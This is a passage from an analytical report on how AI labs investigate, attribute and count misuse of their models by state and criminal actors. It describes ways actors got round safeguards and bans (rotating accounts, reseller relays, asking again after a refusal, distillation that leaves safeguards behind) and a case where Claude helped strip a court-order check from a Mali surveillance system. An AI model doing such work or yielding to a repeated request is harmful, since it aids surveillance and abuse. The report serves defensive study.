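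Tips are valuable for the same reason. Suppose an outside researcher points the lab to 500 accounts, 50 of which belong to an operation. The odds that any one of these accounts belongs to the operation now start at 1 to 9. The same filter would flag 47 or 48 of the 50 and probably none of the other 450.

Nobody outside the labs has the real numbers for this calculation. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's September report gave no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. A lab's false-alarm rate matters to ordinary users as well as to researchers, because a stranger may read the conversations of users who are wrongly flagged.

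### Reading the evidence and joining up accounts

A human investigator has the whole conversation, any uploaded files, and the account's history. The investigator also looks outside the lab, because the lab's records seldom show what happened after the conversation. For example, Anthropic's staff found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that was a word-for-word match for text Claude had written. In another case, they found that a surveillance system someone was building with Claude closely matched a sales brochure that journalists had found among leaked Colombian military files.

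Users' statements about themselves are harder to use. When OpenAI investigated a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, the scammers' messages suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The scammers asked ChatGPT to write their daily reports, and they may have exaggerated their results to impress their bosses.

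The next step is to find the actor's other accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting a political party. The accounts were recognisable because the same program used them all and always asked for 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image descriptions. In a larger case, Anthropic connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to a French advertising agency. All the sites ran on one deployment, and on 11 September 2025 they published nearly identical articles about Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

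Some links are much weaker. Anthropic saw the same commercial virtual private network (VPN) exit point in two of three related surveillance cases in China. Many unrelated customers can share one VPN address, so a match like this is a reason to look further but proves little by itself.

A relay can also mislead an investigator. An account that had drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them produced the application in about an hour.

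One unusual example comes from Anthropic's investigation of distillation, which found that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, was quietly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers. One of these customers, who presumably had no Claude account, was an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. An investigator would have named the wrong party from the account alone, and might have concluded from the content alone that the Russian government was evading Anthropic's regional restrictions.

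### Bans and new safeguards

A lab can ban users without knowing who they are, as long as they have broken its rules. Often the simplest violation is that the user is in a country the lab does not serve. Anthropic used this rule to ban two researchers who were redesigning toxins, even though its classifier had let most of their work through by design, because the same research could lead to new medicines.

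Banned users often return quickly. The operator of the virology platform was back within days, and its customers kept reaching Claude through partners who kept no records of the conversations. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused of the largest distillation campaign it had measured, moved to a second pool of accounts as soon as it lost the first. A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local computers with a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

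The lab also has to choose when to ban the account. A ban stops the harm the lab can see, but it alerts the actor and ends the supply of evidence. Waiting might reveal more accounts or the sponsor, but more people are hurt in the meantime. Anthropic's report includes little about how its staff decide.

After a ban, the lab tries to make the same misuse harder. Anthropic builds automatic detections based on an operation's habits, and in 2026 it introduced new classifiers for weapons development that drew on its investigations. It also told users that it could train safety classifiers on conversations flagged for review. Detectors built this way are best at recognising the kinds of operation that investigators have already found, so the open-ended searches matter for finding other kinds. Safeguards also failed in one of the Chinese surveillance cases, where Claude correctly refused to write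 a report on people the police wanted to control but produced a usable version when the user asked again.

### GTG-20006 and the link to Midnight Blizzard

A lab risks its reputation on a judgement when it attributes an operation to a named actor. The Russian espionage operation that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006, described in its September report, shows how several clues of unequal strength can together support such a judgement.

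The first clue was that one of the operators spoke Russian. This narrows the search less than it seems to, because Anthropic described two groups of Russian-speaking thieves in the same report, and many people outside Russia speak Russian too. The second clue was a handle, "JackPoterz". A handle can help identify someone who has used it elsewhere, such as on a hacking forum, but Anthropic did not connect this one to a named person.

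The targets were much more informative. The group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components, stole a development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering the system. It also targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. A criminal might sell some of this material, but few would spend days studying a drone's parts list.

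Some of the group's victims fit espionage less well. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa, and both spies and fraudsters collect such data. Anthropic disclosed these exceptions, which makes the rest of its account easier to trust.

Anthropic concluded only that its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. This means that the findings do not conflict with that reporting, but Anthropic did not itself make the stronger claim that these people are Midnight Blizzard.

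In a report published on 31 July, Microsoft (2026) attributed the hotel WiFi attacks to a group it calls Storm-2945, which it judged to be part of Midnight Blizzard. The methods resembled those of another Russian group, Forest Blizzard, whose similar operation Microsoft had exposed in April. Microsoft chose Midnight Blizzard because of technical similarities to an earlier part of that group, the way the attackers copied email out of Microsoft's cloud, their approaches to victims through messaging apps, and the kinds of people they targeted. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

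The two companies were almost certainly describing the same operation. Besides the hotel attacks, both reported similar malware. Anthropic listed a program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found a control panel named "CloudSync Console" and malware that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service". Both described malware that stopped a victim's security software from updating.

Their agreement is weaker evidence about who the group works for. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation, and Anthropic then cited the public reporting to support its own attribution. Neither company has published who told whom what. The attribution also depends on three claims: GTG-20006 is Storm-2945, Storm-2945 is part of Midnight Blizzard, and Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR. If each claim were 90 per cent certain and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true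 would be about 73 per cent. Those percentages are only an illustration, and the real ones may be higher, but the conclusion is always less certain than the least certain of the three claims.

A third company, the security vendor ReliaQuest, also investigated the attacks. Its July 2026 report, *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, by Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, found that the methods resembled those of APT28, the Russian military intelligence group also known as Forest Blizzard. ReliaQuest declined to attribute the attacks to APT28 because similar methods were its only evidence, and it wanted a stronger link, such as shared servers, reused code or a mistake by one of the attackers. The servers did not match any known to belong to APT28. If Microsoft is right, this caution kept ReliaQuest from naming the wrong Russian agency. Microsoft may have had an advantage, since it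 runs the email service that the attackers were breaking into.

### What confidence levels mean

Investigators usually attach a level of confidence to an attribution. "Likely" describes how probable a judgement is, while "high confidence" describes how much evidence supports it, how reliable that evidence is, and whether it comes from separate sources. American intelligence agencies publish a scale that defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. Companies do not have to follow it, and one firm's "high confidence" may be another's "medium".

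A confidence level may also apply to only one part of an attribution. Anthropic stated without hedging that an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was aligned with the Chinese government. It had low confidence only in its judgment of whether the operator was a contractor or a member of the state security service. In a separate case involving the monitoring of Chinese dissidents, it had medium confidence that a contractor was doing the work for government clients, and high confidence that one actor was behind two clusters of accounts.

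That pattern is common because it is easier to show that two things share an owner than to show who the owner works for. Capraro and colleagues had high confidence, based on shared registration details, that one actor ran four internet domains, but only low-to-medium confidence about how the attackers first got into the hotel equipment. OpenAI tends to state where accounts originated. It judged that some "very likely" originated in Cambodia and others "likely" originated in China, which does not by itself link the users to a government.

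Anthropic has sometimes claimed high confidence about a sponsor too, as when it linked an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user had given Claude a file that set out the mission and named senior officials as the recipients of the work. Anthropic could therefore read the attacker's instructions, which few security vendors get to do.

### False flags and the declining value of skill

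A false flag is a clue that an attacker plants to blame someone else. Working hours, language and file names are easy to fake. The classic case of a false flag is the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its code contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Conversations with a chatbot seem harder to fake than malware, because people ask for what they actually need. In one OpenAI case, users wrote emails as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy. The recipients saw only English, but the users instructed ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, while Hong Kong normally uses Traditional ones. Most of the activity also fell within mainland business hours. In another OpenAI case, a user asked for tax advice and gave their occupation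 as "scammer". Three Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide who they were when they opened Claude accounts, then named their institutions in the conversations.

This advantage may not last. Anyone who reads threat reports now knows that labs study the language and timing of prompts, and a careful service could have its staff write in a third language at odd hours. So far, the pretences that labs have described seem meant mostly to deceive the model. One person drafting a specification for a weapon to defend Chinese ships against torpedoes told Claude that they were a manufacturer in the American defence sector. That claim might make a model more willing to help, but it would be unlikely to deceive an investigator who could see that the rest was in Chinese and aimed at a Chinese arms maker.

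Skill used to be another clue, because an attack that needed a large team, rare knowledge and custom tools probably had a government behind it. Anthropic now argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since AI can supply much of the labour and knowledge. Its best example is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who worked alone with stolen API keys, targeted 42 organisations, got inside at least 14 and built a search engine of political opponents' personal data. Another is a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that searched continuously for unknown flaws in security products and collected more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

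These hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that one person can now produce work that until recently would have looked like a government team's. Sophistication is therefore no longer a safe guide to who is behind an operation, but investigators, including Anthropic's, still use it as one. In the same report, Anthropic's investigators judged from the breadth and sophistication of the work that a Chinese collector of information on microwave weapons showed "state-grade tradecraft". ReliaQuest's researchers took the hotel attackers' crude redirection of all traffic as a possible sign that the group was less skilled or less careful than APT28. If Microsoft is right, the attackers belonged to one of Russia's most capable espionage groups, which had apparently decided that the crude method was good enough.

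A group's goals are probably a better guide to its identity than its skill, though an imperfect one. The group that included undergraduates gathered material on foreign militaries that would be useful to a state, but the only networks its members broke into by hand belonged to Chinese organisations. One member had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. The members could be contractors in training or students building a portfolio.

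### Leaving the name blank

The person who wrote the torpedo documents is one of those Anthropic could not name. Anthropic assessed that they were associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell to the navy, but said it could not attribute the activity to a specific entity or actor. It had plenty of material, including a proposal of more than 200 pages. But GTG-20006 had left malware, servers and victims that other companies were already studying, and a person who only writes documents leaves no such evidence. Anthropic banned the account even though it could not identify the person behind it.

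Investigators can sometimes identify the operator but not the sponsor. Anthropic traced the 70 false news sites to the French agency, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles, and found no evidence that a government had directed them. In the biology cases, it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The people involved were working scientists, it did not claim that they meant any harm, and naming them could have put them in danger.

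Publication is the last step, and an attribution can lose some of its caution there. Martin kept Anthropic's hedge, writing that the activity "aligned with" Midnight Blizzard. Kitson (2026), in *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine*, cited the same Anthropic report but stated flatly that Midnight Blizzard had used Claude. SecurityBrief Asia was more careful with the hotel attacks, reporting that ReliaQuest had stopped short of an attribution and explaining why.

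## How cases are classified, and what the categories leave out

Firms classify the cases in their threat reports by actor, technique, type of harm, and how much effect the operation had. Each firm does this differently, and some are inconsistent within a single report, so adding up the cases that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published would not give a total that means much.

### Names for actors

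Microsoft names groups after weather, by country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. CrowdStrike, an American security vendor, uses animals, so Microsoft's Forest Blizzard is CrowdStrike's Fancy Bear. Google mostly uses numbers, with the prefix APT for established groups and UNC for clusters of activity it has not yet classified. A reader can't tell from the UNC label how much the investigators know. In February 2026, for example, Google Threat Intelligence Group described UNC2970 as working for the North Korean government and UNC6418 as unattributed.

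Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company's half of a joint disclosure with OpenAI, listed other firms' names for hacking groups beside its own. It said only that Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, "overlaps with" four names used elsewhere: Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel and Bronze University. Microsoft had reason to be careful. According to Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025), each name reflects what one vendor has observed, and vendors can match names when they have observed the same activity. If one vendor sees a campaign's emails, another sees its servers, and two teams of hackers share those servers, the second vendor will count one group where the first counts two, and their names will not match one to one.

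On 2 June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced a joint effort to match their names for threat actors, which CrowdStrike (2025) said was meant to help defenders respond faster. Analysts from the two companies compared what they knew and agreed on matches for more than 80 actors. This improved on earlier tables, which had mostly come from people guessing at matches from public reports. CrowdStrike ruled out a single naming standard as impractical and planned to bring in other firms. But Microsoft alone was tracking more than 300 actors in early 2024, so the first 80 matches covered about a quarter of its list.

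Matching actor names across firms is harder when AI labs are included, because some of the actors they track never access a victim's network. Anthropic uses the label GTG-17001 for the person who drafted torpedo documents with Claude, and that person probably has no label elsewhere.

Anthropic's September report does not explain its case numbers, but they seem to follow a pattern. Those that start with 1 belong to actors in China, and those that start with 2 or 3 to Russian and Iranian ones. The next digit is usually 0 for hacking, 4 for influence or surveillance, 5 for fraud, 6 for distillation and 7 for weapons. This apparent pattern has exceptions. The Russian propagandist in Bangui is GTG-04001, and three Iranian cases in the surveillance chapter have the digit for hacking.

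A GTG number doesn't always stand for one actor. GTG-54006 is a single person in Bangladesh, while GTG-14021 covers three Chinese operations, by a cyber police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau. GTG-24015 covers four people who fed text to different Russian state media outlets. The five biology cases have no numbers, so readers won't be able to tell if one of those researchers turns up in a later report.

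### Techniques, and where AI fits among them

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It lists attackers' goals, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and gives a number to each known way of achieving them. Two vendors who cite the same number mean the same technique, whatever they call the attacker. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems themselves, such as hiding instructions in a document that a model will read.

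A criminal who asks a chatbot for a phishing email doesn't fit well in either. ATT&CK has a number for the email, but it is the same number whether a person or a model wrote it, and ATLAS doesn't help much because nobody has attacked the model. Microsoft therefore proposed nine new categories in February 2024, and was working with MITRE to add them to one catalogue or the other. They cover AI help with:

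- gathering information about targets
- writing scripts
- developing tools
- social engineering, which means deceiving people
- researching software flaws
- crafting payloads, the malicious part of an attack
- evading detection
- getting round security features
- planning and preparing resources

Microsoft called this the full list, but its descriptions of the five groups used two labels that are not on it, one for commands run after a break-in and one for technical translation. It also applied its categories broadly, classifying a Chinese group's questions about intelligence agencies and prominent people as reconnaissance while noting that they resembled ordinary use of a search engine.

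Twenty months later, OpenAI classified two of its three hacking cases using what it called the "LLM ATT&CK Framework" and linked to Microsoft's post. Of the six labels it used, two match Microsoft's list, two are reworded and two are new. OpenAI put a Russian-speaking criminal's work on the systems that control infected machines under "infrastructure profiling" and a Chinese phishing group's similar work under "payload crafting", so an analyst who counted payload crafting across the two cases would miss the criminal's work.

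In its February issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group instead placed each group's requests to Gemini along the stages of an attack. In its chapter on hacking, Anthropic sorted cases mainly by how much of the work the AI did. For weapons, it borrowed diagrams from systems engineering, military targeting, intelligence work and export control. In one, it rated the parts of a Russian drone swarm by Technology Readiness Level, a scale that runs from a basic idea to a system proven in use. These diagrams suit the weapons cases better than ATT&CK would, because those cases involved no intrusions, but they can't be compared with Google's stages or OpenAI's labels.

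### How far an influence operation spread

The labs do share one measure, the Breakout Scale for influence operations, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), sorted operations into six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
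4. Mainstream media outside social networks pick it up.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Researchers rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve, so Nimmo based the scale only on evidence that outsiders can observe from the moment of posting, which makes it quick to apply.

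In September 2026, Anthropic assigned eight of its nine influence cases to numbered categories. The Kenyan account that wrote tweets in batches of 50 was Category One because the tweets stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. The French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but was only Category Two because hardly anybody outside the network responded. An operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, with about 300 fake influencer accounts, was Category Three. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic was Category Four because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its content daily on 98.9 FM and local news outlets carried it.

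The boundaries between the numbered categories are not always clear. Wagner reportedly created Radio Lengo Songo, so the operation was partly broadcasting on its own station. An Iranian opposition group also had its own television and radio outlets, but Anthropic put its operation in Category Two. The ratings may differ because local outlets in the Central African Republic picked up the first operation's material. Anthropic did not rate the four people supplying Russian state media, although some of their material went on air.

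OpenAI has had similar trouble. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put two Chinese campaigns in Category One, which covers activity on a single platform, although it described one campaign's posts as appearing on several. Perhaps OpenAI could trace the posts only on X.

Ratings can also change when outsiders investigate further. In October 2024, OpenAI rated Stop News, an operation run from Russia, as Category Three, mostly because several British websites seemed to have become its partners. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently used technical flaws to put their content on the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two. Its revised account also listed about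 255,000 views for the operation's YouTube channel, but these did not affect the rating because the scale measures spread between communities, not audience size.

The bigger weakness is that some operations can do harm without a large audience. In the Iranian opposition case, the operators had Claude copy a real activist's writing style and hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who apparently did not know that an AI was writing. The operators sent one invented news story to just over 30 people, an audience that hardly registers on the Breakout Scale. But they were also compiling profiles of Iranians that included their arrest histories, and those people could be in danger.

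The UAE case has the same problem at the other end of the scale. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. In the overview of its influence chapter, Anthropic described ghost-written testimony being delivered in a live session of the council, but in the case study it said it could not confirm that any testimony had reached its intended audience. If a speech like that changed a vote, the operation would belong in Category Six, even if the public never heard of it.

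*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations designed to go viral but gives misleading results for others. It proposes a framework that also accounts for individual conversations between people and AI, fake personas that win acceptance in a community, and information contained in the models. Many competing frameworks exist. veraAI's *Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) lists six, three of which deal specifically with impact.

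SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further and argues that influence can only be measured as a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. On that view, reach is at best an intermediate variable. This is right in principle, but investigators almost never know what would have happened otherwise. For example, nobody knows how voters in Bangui would have felt about France without the radio station's broadcasts.

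### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, so measuring it requires the same comparison. Anthropic defined it in September as the "AI capability boost", or how much more harm AI had caused, and looked for it in speed, scale and depth. But an attacker can become more capable before causing any harm. The Yemeni weapons engineers who used Claude for guidance software may have done so, since they test-fired a rocket and the test apparently failed.

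Anthropic's cases illustrate each of the three dimensions:

- **Speed.** One intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.
- **Scale.** A Chinese unit that collected intelligence on religious groups, and had once needed several teams of analysts, now produced thousands of investigations a month from a single office.
- **Depth.** Someone with no Arabic kept up a recruitment effort in Syrian dialect for several days.

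Anthropic could not observe how well the same people would have done without AI. The French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 organisations. If this person could have broken into 2 of them without AI, AI multiplied the result by seven; if 10, by 1.4. Anthropic's evidence is compatible with both. Its judgement that such work would recently have needed many skilled people is plausible, but it is an expert estimate, not a measurement.

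A gain in speed at one stage can also overstate the gain for the whole operation. If AI makes half of an operation's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole operation takes 55 per cent as long, so it is only about 1.8 times faster.

The other companies tend to judge uplift by whether anything is new. In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that the hackers in all its cases, like the Chinese phishing group, had gained no new offensive ability. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities". By Anthropic's measure, the phishing group did get some uplift, because it worked faster. Anthropic said that none of its own hacking cases depended on an entirely novel technique, but it still concluded that AI had changed the economics of attacks. The companies may disagree less about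 what happened than their summaries suggest.

Anthropic's estimates of uplift were not always high. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with two of the company's weaker models, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.

### Types of harm

The table sets the seven areas in Anthropic's September 2026 report against OpenAI's groupings of October 2025 and Google's of February 2026.

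| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Cyber operations | Divided among AI-augmented operations, agentic AI and AI-integrated malware |
| Influence operations | Covert influence operations | Information operations |
| Surveillance | Authoritarian-linked abuses | No separate group |
| Scams and fraud | Scams | No separate group |
| Biological misuse | No separate group | No separate group |
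| Conventional weapons | No separate group | No separate group |
| Distillation | No separate group | Model extraction |

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly group cases by the harm, while Google mostly groups them by how attackers use AI. Google also had a group for underground services that sell access to models, while Anthropic discussed such services under cyber operations. A company with an empty cell may still have had such cases and chosen to write about others.

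Many cases fit more than one category. The Russian operator in Bangui also kept files on opposition politicians, but Anthropic classified the case as influence. A Chinese operation that tracked Uyghurs in Syria also planned to discredit Uyghur journalists, and was classified as surveillance. One Iranian actor compiled targeting handbooks on American warships and helped design a mass surveillance system. That case was also classified as surveillance, though the handbooks would also have fit in the weapons chapter. OpenAI classified a request for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media as influence, because the same accounts were producing propaganda. Counting surveillance cases by chapter therefore misses some of them.

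### A surveillance system for Mali

One of the more serious cases in Anthropic's report fits badly in almost every category. An apparently independent consultant built a phone surveillance system, Lakana 360, for Mali's intelligence service. It covers all three of the country's mobile operators and can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and the consultant had Claude remove that check from the part of the system that writes dossiers on phone numbers. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

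The case is classified by actor as GTG-50027, which identifies the consultant, not the agency that uses the system. The label "state-linked" would be correct, but it would apply equally to a volunteer who admired the agency. The number also resembles those assigned to the hacktivist and the extortionists, not the one assigned to the UAE operation, which also worked for a government.

The closest match by technique is Microsoft's category for developing tools, which would also cover a teenager writing a first virus. ATT&CK describes break-ins, and Anthropic did not report one in this case. ATLAS doesn't apply either, because nobody attacked a model. The case falls below Category One on the Breakout Scale because the consultant published nothing.

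Nobody outside Mali's intelligence service is likely to find out how much uplift Claude provided. One person did the work of an engineering team, and the system covers about 25 million SIM cards, but the government would have had the same SIM cards to monitor without Claude. It could also have bought a system from a commercial vendor, such as the one Anthropic described in the same chapter. Claude may have made the system cheaper, made it arrive sooner, or made it possible at all, and these would be very different amounts of uplift.

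Under the remaining scheme, type of harm, the case fits Anthropic's surveillance area and roughly fits OpenAI's authoritarian-linked abuses. OpenAI's group also includes a user who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would warn when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people travelled. The user never asked for help building it, and OpenAI could not confirm that it existed. A tally by type of harm would count that proposal and Mali's working system once each. None of the four schemes records the facts that matter most about Lakana 360, which are that it was finished, that it went into use and that banning the consultant did not stop it.

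### Why the cases do not add up

Requests that look harmless on their own, which OpenAI puts in a "gray zone", are also hard to count because they count as misuse only because of who is asking. One Korean-language cluster, for example, asked for help with a browser extension and a draft privacy policy. Investigators can classify a translated email as "social engineering" only once they know that the sender is a thief. The number of cases reported for every technique therefore depends on how many attackers a lab has identified, and will rise as the lab gets better at identifying them.

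Reports also put attempts and successes in the same categories. Microsoft filed a Chinese group's requests for malicious code under scripting techniques, although the model had declined them. In Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. Sometimes the company doesn't know the outcome. Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that a criminal had planned to use an AI-built exploit widely, and that Google's discovery "may have prevented" it.

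The cases also differ in whether the AI helped the attackers or did the work itself. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers building AI into their existing work to gain speed and scale, and Microsoft (2026) reported that same spring that a human was typically still running the attack. In September, Anthropic found that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its report. The difference could reflect a real change over six months or Anthropic's choice of its most novel cases. The two companies may also be using words differently, since the attackers in Anthropic's report still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, which Microsoft might well call a human in the loop.

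More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, and Anthropic treats the two as separate. In several of the most serious break-ins it has reported, a person directed every step, so ranking cases by autonomy would put some of the worst near the bottom.

Contractors make it hard to count how many states are involved. OpenAI judged that one Chinese cluster was probably a private technology company's social media team, working for several provincial governments. A reader could count that as one company, several government clients or one country. The French advertising agency changed the political positions it promoted to suit whichever client was paying. An Istanbul company sold an election-manipulation platform for use in Malaysia and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. If it had won the contract, the same software might have been classified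 as a state case instead of a commercial one.

Distillation differs from the other categories because its direct victim is the company whose model is copied. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that it doesn't typically put ordinary users at risk, and found that researchers and private companies were responsible, not government hackers. It still included these cases in the same report as North Korean spies. One reason to group them is that a model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the harvested conversations contained little about either. But this is a risk of later misuse, while the propaganda and theft in the other cases had already happened.

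Distillation's share of misuse depends on the unit of measurement. Anthropic's September report has 39 numbered cases, and seven of them, or 18 per cent, are about distillation. Measured in exchanges with Claude, nearly all misuse is distillation, though most of the hacking cases have no figure. Anthropic's totals for five of the Chinese labs, over periods of two weeks to three months, add up to about 190 million exchanges, while the fake dating apps produced about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Counting victims, if that were possible, would give another ranking.

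### The missing denominator

By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on over 40 networks in 20 months. Anthropic's September report described 44 cases, including the five in biology, from about eight months. These numbers don't show whether Claude attracts more misuse than ChatGPT, because OpenAI counts networks, one of Anthropic's cases can contain three operations, and both companies chose what to publish. Neither company gave a total to compare its number with, such as how many accounts it examined or how many it banned for the same reason.

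The number of cases a company publishes is the product of three things:

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

Suppose a lab has 1,000 cases of misuse in one year, detects 5 per cent of them and publishes a fifth of those, so it reports 10. The next year it has only 800 cases, but better software detects 12.5 per cent, and the lab again publishes a fifth, so it reports 20. Misuse has fallen by 20 per cent while the published count has doubled. Only the lab knows both how many cases it found and how many it published, and even the lab can't fully correct for this because it can't observe the actual total.

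Companies occasionally publish figures closer to a rate. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them, and that people used it to identify scams millions of times a month. If both figures count the same sort of use, scammers were using ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month, while OpenAI's report described a handful of scam networks.

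Anthropic came closer still in its biology chapter. It examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is more informative than another striking case because it covers a defined group over a defined period and includes the innocent results. But the review could cover only accounts that Anthropic had already connected to those institutions, and Anthropic did not say how many of the efforts worried it.

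### Possible fixes

Microsoft and CrowdStrike could add the AI labs' numbers for threat groups to their table wherever a lab and a vendor have seen the same servers or malware. MITRE could settle on one list of AI-assisted techniques, which would at least stop companies from renaming each other's categories, though neither change would help with Lakana 360.

A short standard record for each case would help more. It could state who operated the account, who the client was, whether the AI advised or acted, whether the model refused, and how far the operation got: requested, produced, deployed or known to have caused harm. Labs often know most of this already but scatter it through their case studies. OpenAI's travel-warning proposal would be recorded as "produced" and Lakana 360 as "deployed". The harm stage would often be blank, and readers might wrongly take that to mean no harm occurred.

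Labs could supply the denominator by publishing how many accounts they reviewed and banned in each area. Readers could then distinguish changes in what labs publish from changes in what they find, but the figures would still rise whenever detection improved.

Random sampling avoids that problem. A lab could draw conversations at random, regardless of what its filters had flagged, and have reviewers classify them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. This should work reasonably well for something as common as scams, but it would fail for spies because they are so rare. The invented figures used earlier for false alarms assumed 2,000 state operators among a billion users. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 users would contain 0.2 operators on average, and reviewers would have to go through the conversations of about a million people, nearly all of them innocent, to find two.

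## How evidence passes between companies and to governments

A company that catches a threat actor usually has evidence that others could use. An AI lab may know which email address the actor registered with, which social network the actor's propaganda targeted, and which organisations the actor planned to break into. Companies pass most of this on voluntarily, through channels ranging from a message between two investigators to a federal clearinghouse.

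### Tips from one lab to another

OpenAI tipped off Anthropic directly about a Kenyan account that wrote political tweets in batches of 50. Anthropic could easily have missed the account without the tip, because a marketing agency might make the same request.

Labs need such tips because threat actors use several models at once. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that the company's second investigation of the Russian operation found the operators trying to make YouTube videos with other companies' AI tools. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, Ben Nimmo told reporters the same month that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how an actor uses any one model. OpenAI also confirmed that an actor it had disrupted earlier was the one Anthropic had recently flagged in a threat report. The match came too late to help OpenAI catch anyone,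 but it suggested that the same people were using both companies' models. Neither lab could have learned this from its own records alone.

No published rule requires a lab to send tips or specifies what they should contain. A useful tip must include something the receiving lab can search for, such as an email address, a handle or a distinctive style of request. The receiving lab can't inspect the sender's logs, so it has to find its own evidence before it bans a customer.

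Tips don't help against an actor who moves to a model that no lab monitors. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that Anthropic had seen actors switch to open-source models once its safeguards and bans made Claude too much trouble to use.

### Platforms and victims

A lab can sometimes warn a platform before an influence operation starts. Social networks detect an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see it on Claude "while the operation is still being built", as WDBO, a Florida radio station, quoted the company. The platform may have nothing to remove then, though it could watch the accounts as they appear.

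In its September report, Anthropic said of each case that it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Readers can't tell from this who received what. The wording also fits some cases badly. The obvious authority to tell about Mali's phone surveillance system would be the Malian government, whose intelligence service was the customer.

Victims often have the most to gain from a lab's evidence. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. Breach-notification laws generally require the organisation that lost the data to inform the people affected, but some of those 200 customers may not have known they had lost any. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous campaign and said it had notified affected organisations as appropriate, a step it took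 voluntarily.

Anthropic also publishes indicators of compromise in its reports, such as a web domain one of the extortionists had registered that imitated the French national police. Anyone can search their logs for these indicators, but the attackers can read them too and will probably replace them. Indicators that a lab shares privately should stay useful for longer, but they reach fewer defenders.

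### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

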